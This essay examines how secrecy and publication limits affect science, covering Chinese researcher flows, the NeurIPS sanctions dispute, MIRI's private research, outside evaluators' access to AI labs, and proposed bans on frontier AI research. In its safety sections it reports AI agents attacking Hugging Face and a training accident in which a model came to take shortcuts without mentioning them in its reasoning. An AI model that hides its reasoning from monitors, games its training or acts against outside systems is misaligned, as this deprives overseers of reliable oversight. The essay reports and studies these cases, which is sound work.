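The United States seems to have lost more people who had not yet arrived than people who were already there. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used academics' online CVs to follow about 129,000 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese students who earned American degrees became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country.

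If both reductions applied to the same group of students, their combined effect would be:

0.85 × 0.96 = 0.82

The country would have about 18 per cent fewer of these graduates, mostly because fewer students would enrol.

The decline began about two years before the China Initiative, so the Initiative can't have started it. Flynn and colleagues attribute it mainly to a sense that the United States had become hostile. Chinese enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states, and earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals that could explain the change. Publication rules might also deter foreign students who felt targeted by them, even if few of their papers would ever need review.

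Chinese universities were also improving, which gave students more reason to stay. Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of the researchers sampled at NeurIPS in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 per cent, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China in 2026 that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, two of China's best.

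### The work of those who stayed

The investigations also seem to have harmed research by scientists who never moved. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The NIH investigations were therefore less likely to affect the second group.

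The scientists with ties to China later published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 per cent. Their work may have become less useful, or other researchers may have become reluctant to cite it. The gap first appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or on collaboration with China.

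Jia and colleagues found some evidence that these scientists also became more likely to move abroad, but too few did so to explain the fall in citations. Interviews with 12 scientists suggested other causes. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them almost had to close a laboratory. Others had lost access to Chinese students, collaborators or equipment. Several had changed the direction of their research because they no longer wanted to start projects with colleagues in China.

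Researchers in other sciences changed topic too. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked with other foreigners. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding than expected and moved further from their earlier subjects. Gang Chen, for example, switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

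Changing topic protected some scientists' funding, but not in the most politically sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics. It also did not protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. By the end of 2021, about 8 per cent of the scientists with ties to China had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Some of those who stopped may still have been doing research at companies that do not publish.

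The affected scientists could still publish, so these losses came from broken collaborations, lost grants and caution. A publication restriction would have some of the same effects if it made researchers avoid foreign colleagues, which US deemed-export rules already give them a reason to do.

### Who lost more?

Research in China suffered as well. Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese scientists who had worked closely with Americans but not Europeans with those who had done the reverse. After 2018 the first group's citations fell by 6 per cent relative to the second group's, and its papers in top journals fell by about 9 per cent. The declines were largest among the most productive scientists, especially in fields that Americans led.

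Chinese authors could not easily replace their American co-authors. They lost about four times as many papers as the Americans' share of the writing would predict. If an American wrote a quarter of a paper, the Chinese author lost about one whole paper, as if the paper could not have existed without the American.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that, without the US measures, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. But the loss was only about 4 per cent of all Chinese papers, and China's scientific output kept growing. China probably lost more than the United States, because the effect on each researcher was similar and 146,000 Chinese researchers had been working with Americans.

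Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found that researchers in China who had relied on American science cited it less after 2016, particularly the most recent and advanced work, but their output fell little or not at all. The two studies are compatible if losing an American co-author does more harm than reading fewer American papers. But Chinese researchers could still look up any American paper they needed, so Flynn and colleagues' result does not show that withholding papers would have been harmless.

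Slowing Chinese science was not the official purpose of the Initiative. A government with that goal might accept a similar loss to its own research, but if the aim was only to stop spies, the Initiative damaged a great deal of legitimate research to catch a few people.

### Five days at NeurIPS

In March 2026, an American sanctions rule briefly threatened to limit who could submit papers to NeurIPS. The rule was much closer to a publication restriction than the China Initiative had been. Chinese researchers and institutions reacted within days.

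The California-based foundation that runs the conference said in its handbook for authors, released on 23 March, that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference had previously excluded only organisations on one US Treasury list, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. But the handbook linked to a search tool that covered far more organisations. Various US agencies had imposed sanctions on Huawei, the drone maker DJI and Beihang University, among others, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

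On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for the conference. By Thursday two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had turned down senior roles there, Caixin reported. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a sanctioned institution, joined the protest by refusing to review papers.

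On Friday the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. CAST's *Statement* (2026) added that researchers applying for its projects could no longer list 2026 NeurIPS papers as representative achievements. CAST would still recognise the papers' academic influence if Chinese scientific societies had evaluated them fairly.

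The conference reversed the rule the same day. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and explained that a miscommunication with its lawyers had led it to link to a tool much broader than the law required. It restored the narrower restriction and again welcomed papers from everyone the law allowed.

CAST kept its penalties in place after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies were also asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

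The boycott does not show what researchers would have done on their own, because the bodies that called for it also influenced their funding and careers. Researchers may also have ignored it. When the China Computer Federation downgraded another AI conference, Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to it, although visa problems kept many from attending, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

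For the United States, the greater risk may be that the conference moves abroad. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, so an effective boycott would have removed much of the programme. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that some critics suggested putting the foundation outside American jurisdiction. American researchers could still attend a foreign conference, but their government would have less influence over its rules.

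The US government has backed down from a similar restriction before. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under trade embargoes. This let journals keep reviewing and copyediting papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba.

### China's controls on people and technology

China has concentrated on keeping its AI experts at home. According to The Decoder, the government advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States, because it feared data leaks, technology theft and recruitment by foreign companies. Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that AI staff at private companies such as DeepSeek, including founders, executives and researchers, now need permission to leave the country. China had long imposed similar controls on executives of state-owned companies and on researchers in sensitive fields.

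Investment rules that took effect on 1 July added limits on sending technical staff overseas and on training or advising people there, in connection with exports that China prohibits. An engineer could therefore need approval even for a temporary project at a company's foreign office.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This resembles the American exclusion for fundamental research, and neither government would gain much from requiring licenses to export technology that anyone can download.

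The exemption could even encourage Chinese companies to publish, since publishing a technique would make it easier to use abroad. But the exemption applies to technology that is already public, so it is unclear whether a company could freely publish a new finding about a listed technology. If officials treated publication as an export, the draft would in effect restrict publication.

### Why DeepSeek publishes

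DeepSeek has released the weights of its models and published detailed papers on how it trained them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy could protect an AI company only briefly, because competitors would catch up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned together.

Liang believed that DeepSeek lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract such people. Researchers feel a sense of achievement when others build on their work, and they respect a company that contributes openly. Stern found the same motive among biologists. Apple's managers recognised it in 2016, so it evidently matters to employers in the United States as well as in China.

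Liang's account gives only one employer's view, so it can't establish how many recruits would have refused to work for a more secretive company. DeepSeek was also much less famous then than OpenAI or Google, so it had more reputation to gain from publishing and less of a lead to lose. If DeepSeek takes the lead, it may become more secretive, as Sutskever expected OpenAI to.

The travel controls make part of this offer less attractive. A DeepSeek researcher can win recognition abroad by publishing a paper, but may need permission to present it there or to accept a foreign job it leads to.

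### Holding people or holding papers

Restricting publication keeps findings out of print, but researchers can still take their knowledge to a foreign employer. Travel controls that stop researchers from leaving may protect experience that papers do not convey, but they do not stop a rival from copying a published method.

Travel controls also do less direct harm to other researchers at home, who can still read and build on the work. A publication restriction denies them access along with the foreign rival. But researchers who cannot travel may lose foreign collaborators, and Aghion and colleagues' results suggest that such losses do considerable harm.

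A travel ban can also discourage people from coming back. The Australian Institute of International Affairs warns that researchers who take a job in China might not be free to leave again. The 87 researchers of Chinese origin who stayed in the United States now have to consider that risk. If enough of them stay away, China could lose more experts than its controls keep in the country. The controls are too recent for anyone to have measured this.

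Democracies can't easily copy China's approach, because their private-sector researchers are normally free to quit and move abroad. The Australian article rejects exit bans but suggests that governments could ask for cooling-off periods or repayment from strategically important people whose training was publicly funded. Such conditions might delay a move to a rival, but they would also make the training less attractive.

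An American restriction on publication would leave researchers free to move abroad, while DeepSeek's staff may not be free to do so. The US government could reduce the risk of departing researchers taking secrets with them by admitting fewer foreigners to sensitive work, as the NSA's proposed clearance rule might do. But the fall in the number of Chinese doctoral students suggests that many researchers would then not come to the United States at all.

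## Secrecy and the pace of AI safety research

Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Some safety researchers have kept their findings secret because they feared helping others build dangerous systems. Frontier labs also withhold evidence about safety, mainly to protect trade secrets. Either kind of secrecy could slow safety research. It might even slow AI development in general, because companies sometimes hold back when they cannot control what they have built. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

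### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Executive director Nate Soares explained the decision in MIRI's *2018 Update*.

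MIRI was looking for an alternative to the usual way of training AI, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its results. It hoped to find methods people could understand from the start, but feared the same ideas might help others build more capable systems.

Soares compared possible safety discoveries to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for each answer instead of a single number. This shows how large the errors could be but does not make calculations faster, so a safety discovery of this sort would be harmless to publish. Publishing one more like probability theory could do harm. A programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability theory, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind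 its own ideas would be, so it preferred to delay publishing them, possibly for a very long time.

MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its researchers' work. Some had been avoiding promising ideas because they did not yet know whether the ideas were dangerous. At closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time and did not seem to help them much. Soares compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

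Critics of publication restrictions predict the opposite effect, but this evidence consists of the researchers' own impressions, which something other than secrecy may explain. Two years later, MIRI observed that small research retreats often produced unusually good conversations, and thought their novelty and short length were probably part of the reason. An open retreat might have worked just as well.

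### The costs MIRI expected

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and to judge how good they were, because it could try out fewer collaborations. Visitors and researchers elsewhere would give it less useful feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money. People outside MIRI studying the same problems would lose a collaborator. The institute planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full.

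By late 2018 MIRI had added two research staff towards a goal of ten for 2018 and 2019, but it was too soon after the announcement to tell whether secrecy had deterred anyone. MIRI had also changed whom it could hire. It had previously depended on an unusual kind of mathematician, but now thought that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to its new research, which should have made hiring easier.

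Donors do not seem to have lost interest in MIRI, which received about $6.4 million in 2020, mostly from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It decided against a formal fundraiser that winter partly because of this support. But large donors, unlike the general public, may have been able to ask about the private work.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about. Soares wrote that the main private project had "largely failed", since neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep prioritizing it. They also felt it was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left because MIRI was turning away from the work that suited them.

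Soares suggested three possible causes: mistakes in carrying out the project, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the theory. Secrecy could have contributed to any of these, though he did not list it. An outside mathematician who read the theory in 2018 might have found a flaw that took MIRI two years to notice. But Soares said few outsiders understood MIRI's published work well, so its papers might have attracted little useful criticism.

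### Why MIRI's failure proves little about secrecy

One small institute's history isn't enough to isolate the effect of secrecy. MIRI changed its research topic and its publication policy at nearly the same time, starting the new research in 2017 and announcing the policy in 2018. The pandemic then closed its office and scattered its staff. The project was also a long shot that could easily have failed even if MIRI had published its work.

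MIRI still published some work, including a new mathematical framework for describing an agent and its surroundings. Comparing this work with the private research would not show how secrecy affected the pace of research, because MIRI considered its public work unrepresentative of its overall research. Its leaders were also pessimistic about most proposals that other groups had published, so open research had not produced a solution that satisfied them either.

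A better test would compare groups working on similar problems, some that published and some that didn't. Even then, secrecy would make the results hard to judge. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's private ideas were good but progressed too slowly, or were never promising. For example, Soares reported solving the original version of a problem about how an AI system could trust its successors, but gave no date for the paper.

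In 2018, MIRI planned to concentrate on research and leave outreach to others. It later moved most of its effort from technical research to communications and policy, including drafting an international treaty on AI. Secrecy is much less useful to MIRI now that it wants to persuade governments.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Frontier labs have evidence that nobody else can collect about the most capable AI models. Several have invited outside evaluators to examine it, which raises the question of what those evaluators may disclose.

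In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

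The companies worried about trade secrets, particularly if evaluators worked inside their offices and could take what they learned to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. That bar would make leaks less likely, but it would also prevent the same person from comparing how two companies handle a problem. It could also leave some evaluations short of staff, because few organisations have the expertise to do this work.

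In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on by 8 October. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

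On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR sent six people, who can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

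Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company wanted evaluators to see the private evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. This compromise between secrecy and publication works only if people can trust conclusions they cannot check.

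### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's first reports after this announcement show how much the compromise can leave out. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Such a speedup matters for safety because systems could become more powerful before anyone has learned to control them.

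METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what was missing. They still could not check whether METR had interpreted that evidence correctly, even though both METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about parts of it.

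The difference between Anthropic's public and private statements was small but important. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

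Someone who read only the public version could have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The private evidence therefore affected how METR judged a safety commitment, but did not lead to a dispute over the immediate danger.

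An earlier review shows what outsiders can contribute when a company describes its evidence. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about the use of AI models, which METR thought had too small a sample and too little detail in its questions. Anthropic had summarised the survey's results, so METR could explain publicly why it found them unconvincing. Much of the other evidence was private, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

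OpenAI has made similar agreements. In August the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand records of what the agents had done. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) noted that OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from omissions that the report identified.

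In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo announced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

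Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could stop Apollo from publishing a correct warning that has no written record. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of an earlier promise to give them the same access as employees.

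### Employees who want to speak

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted with three researchers. The company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It argued that keeping its systems safe required a high level of trust among the people working on them.

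This case is weak evidence about publication limits. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information, which does not mean that they wanted to publish research or that the information concerned safety. The dismissals could still make other employees more cautious about discussing their work with outsiders, even when the rules allow it.

Researchers can still put considerable pressure on their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described how the best-known scientists at OpenAI and other labs openly challenged company policy, partly because they were hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top researchers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism.

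These accounts suggest that some researchers will leave over how a company handles danger. They are weaker evidence that researchers leave because they cannot publish. The two motives may overlap if a company uses its publication rules to hide a danger, and doing so might drive out more people than delaying ordinary technical papers would.

Staff at Google DeepMind, which already holds back some papers, have petitioned against a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, a summary of a Washington Post report. They want to be able to tell the public about the dangers of AI. Dozens joined a staff discussion of the clause, Wilkins reported, and some compared it to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*.

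Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has started removing the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee thought a clause the company could not enforce served mainly to intimidate people.

An embargo gives a frustrated researcher a reason to change employers. A contract clause banning criticism for life does not, because it would still apply after the researcher resigned. The clause could instead deter people from joining. Google's decision to remove it from new contracts fits this explanation, though the company may have just realised that it was unpopular and of little legal use.

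### What safety research needs from others

AI companies learn about one another's safety methods, such as how to monitor a model or train it to behave well, mainly from published papers and risk reports. Cotra, who works at METR, said that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately. Cotra thought that the published documents usually contained too little detail for another company to repeat the work.

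Published evidence also lets outside scientists join the discussion. They stand to gain less from faster progress than company employees do, so they may judge the risks differently. They can also judge the evaluators. If METR published only a verdict, no outsider could tell whether METR had investigated well or had been too friendly to the company that gave it access.

Of the 9,439 published papers on generative AI that Strauss and colleagues collected, 1,178, or about one in eight, concerned safety or reliability. AI companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias that appear once people use them. Universities can't easily fill this gap, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. The paper count doesn't measure how many findings the companies kept private.

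Researchers outside AI companies depend heavily on open-weight models because they can usually study only the answers of private ones. They can examine the calculations inside an open-weight model, retrain it and see how its behaviour changes. Other researchers can then repeat the experiment on the same model, even after the developer has released a new one.

Without open weights, a researcher who wants to look inside a model needs the owner's permission. Goodfire, which specialises in this research, will send staff to OpenAI to study its models. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Few university groups are likely to get similar access.

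Researchers cannot answer every question by studying open-weight models, because the strongest models are private and a safeguard that works on a weaker one may fail on them. Investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn what its agents did to Hugging Face, and studying an open-weight model could not have replaced those records. Releasing a model's weights also creates a risk, since people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

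The best open-weight models now come from China, so American safety researchers rely partly on what Chinese companies choose to release. China's proposed export controls exempt technology that is already public, but these researchers would lose out if the companies released fewer models in future. An American rule against releasing weights would similarly hurt researchers everywhere. Either country could therefore slow safety research even if it left safety papers unrestricted.

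### A mistake that others can avoid

In October 2026 Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which describes an accident during one of its training runs. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to check for cheating. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

The model's reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

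Other companies can act on this finding without access to Google's model or code. They can check whether any penalty in their own training affects the written reasoning, and compare what a model writes with what it does. University researchers can try to reproduce the effect in an open-weight model and find out how strong a penalty must be to cause it.

If Google had kept the accident secret, another company might have made the same mistake and welcomed the drop in openly discussed shortcuts. Its safety staff would then have relied on a warning system that no longer worked properly. Counting emigrating researchers or lost papers would not measure this harm.

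Google released this result even though its publication rules have become stricter, so commercial caution does not prevent all publication of safety failures. We do not know how many similar accidents companies have kept to themselves.

### Publishing safety work and withholding the rest

Some people reply that safety papers help make AI more capable as well as safer. For example, researchers developed methods of training models on human preferences partly to make AI behave as people intended, and companies later used those methods to make chatbots such as ChatGPT more useful. American safety papers may therefore help a rival country build more capable AI.

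The reply is strongest for the kind of research MIRI did, since a new theory of how to build AI could have almost any application. It is much weaker for a report that a particular penalty made a model hide its shortcuts. Soares also acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if advanced AI arrived soon, because other researchers would have less time to turn abstract ideas into more capable systems. AI has progressed rapidly since 2018, which weakens MIRI's case for secrecy. But AI models now help with research, so a rival might apply a published idea much faster than MIRI could have expected.

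One compromise is to publish safety research and withhold capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more capable. Companies could then warn one another about failures without revealing their best training methods. This works well for findings that clearly belong in one category, but much of the most useful evidence belongs in both.

| Information | How it helps safety | How it could help a rival |
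|---|---|---|
| An account of a failed safety measure | Others can avoid the mistake | It saves a wasted training run |
| How much AI speeds up a company's research | Outsiders can judge how fast the risk is growing | It may reveal which uses of AI work best |
| A record of how quickly models are improving | Outsiders can notice sudden acceleration | It shows how far ahead the company is |
| How a monitor detects bad behaviour | Others can test and copy it | Attackers may learn how to avoid it |

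The dispute over METR's assessment concerned the second row. Anthropic removed evidence because it could speed up other developers, but METR needed that evidence to judge the risk. A person familiar with earlier dealings between evaluators and labs told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and cuts.

In November, OpenAI chose to publish its record of how well its models predicted unseen text during the first stage of training. METR used the data to calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. A rule that required companies to withhold all capabilities research would probably have kept this warning of faster progress from the public.

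Someone must also decide which category a finding belongs in. A company has a reason to call an embarrassing result commercially sensitive, and a government agency may be too cautious, as the wartime patent reviewers were. Abuse is easier to notice when evaluators can tell readers what a company has removed, as METR and Apollo can. But an evaluator cannot fully explain why the missing evidence matters without revealing some of it.

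Companies could instead share sensitive safety findings only with one another, much as American physicists circulated their fission papers privately in 1940. MIRI similarly planned to decide case by case which groups should see a result. Cotra noted that AI companies had already tried private sharing and found it very difficult. Private sharing would also exclude the universities and independent researchers who already have the least access.

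If labs let only their safety staff publish, researchers who care about publishing would have a reason to move into safety work instead of leaving the country. Others would have an equally good reason to describe their capabilities research as safety research, which would make the two even harder to distinguish.

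## Proposals to ban or classify some AI research

Some people who work on AI safety want governments to stop part of capabilities research, whether or not anyone publishes it. MIRI, which has kept most of its research secret since 2018, has drafted a treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues propose the halt, which might last for decades, because they think such a system could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe.

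The treaty is meant to slow capabilities research, while critics of publication restrictions treat slower research as a harm. A supporter of the treaty could therefore read the studies of wartime secrecy as evidence that restricting publication works. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, sacrifice useful new capabilities and impose costs on industry, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

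### What the treaty would restrict

The treaty would limit computing as well as research. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI models.

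Scher and colleagues argue that computing limits would fail on their own, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that 16 H100s would need two years to train today would take them less than a month in three years' time:

730 days ÷ 3³ = 27 days

Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention might come with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

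The treaty would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites to avoid monitoring, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, could continue freely if it did not make AI more capable in general. Governments would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

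Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by controlling publication and funding. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so these controls could make dangerous work socially unacceptable among them. The controls would probably have the most effect in universities, where careers depend on papers and grants. Controls on papers and public grants would do little to slow the frontier labs closest to building superintelligence, because these companies pay for their own research and already keep much of it private.

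The full treaty would go much further. Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also want to give displaced experts a reason to comply. Their model is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build weapons.

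### How many people governments would have to watch

The number of people whom a ban would affect depends on how broadly governments define the research. Scher and colleagues give these rough estimates.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
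| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier development. Governments could plausibly interview many of them and track where they work. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check or strengthen compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors and software that monitors employees' computers.

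Another proposal is prepublication review of research that would still be legal but close to the banned kind. Reviewers would check that each paper contained no banned research, and software could do some of the checking to save time. Computer scientists in these fields could no longer develop their code in public, as many do now.

Review might catch honest mistakes, but people running a secret project would not submit their papers. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against such projects. Some rule-breakers might also post their results online out of conviction, which would help inspectors find them.

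These checks could drive people out of research that remained legal. A scientist in a related field might have to work alongside a government auditor, answer questions from foreign officials and leave personal devices outside the laboratory. Many researchers would probably find this harder to tolerate than DeepMind's six-month embargo.

### A guess that effort would fall by at least 90 per cent

Scher informally guesses that the ban would reduce the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher assumes that penalties, possibly including prison, would deter people, that the research would acquire a stigma, that investors would withdraw, and that most people and companies would obey the law, as they usually do. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. The paper cites general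 research on deterrence but no data from a comparable ban on research.

Even a fall of this size might leave a substantial programme. If effort is proportional to staff, the remaining 10 per cent would equal 500 of the 5,000 people at leading companies. That may be as many people as are critical to frontier development today. The group would probably lack some of the best researchers, and it would struggle to find enough chips for large experiments.

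Small experiments would be much harder to stop. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers created about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, too little for inspectors to detect reliably. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, and testing them at that scale takes far more computing.

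The number of researchers will matter less as AI systems do more of the research. A secret group with a capable model and enough chips might need very few people. Governments could then prevent every expert from emigrating and still fail to stop the work.

### Classifying AI research in the United States

A government could classify AI research instead of banning it, and let approved people continue in secret. Mark and Scher examine an American scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which could make some AI findings classified from the moment they are created ("born secret"), even in a private company or university. They argue that the scheme would strengthen American competitiveness by keeping valuable ideas from rivals. Critics of secrecy predict the opposite, but Mark and Scher do not try to measure either effect.

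A court would first have to decide whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the research. It almost certainly covers academic research and probably covers commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. Weaker protection for commercial research would help the government, because companies do most of the leading work. Algorithms that people write and discuss are likely to count as speech, but a model's weights probably don't, because they are instructions to a machine. The government might therefore find it easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop a professor from explaining how to build one.

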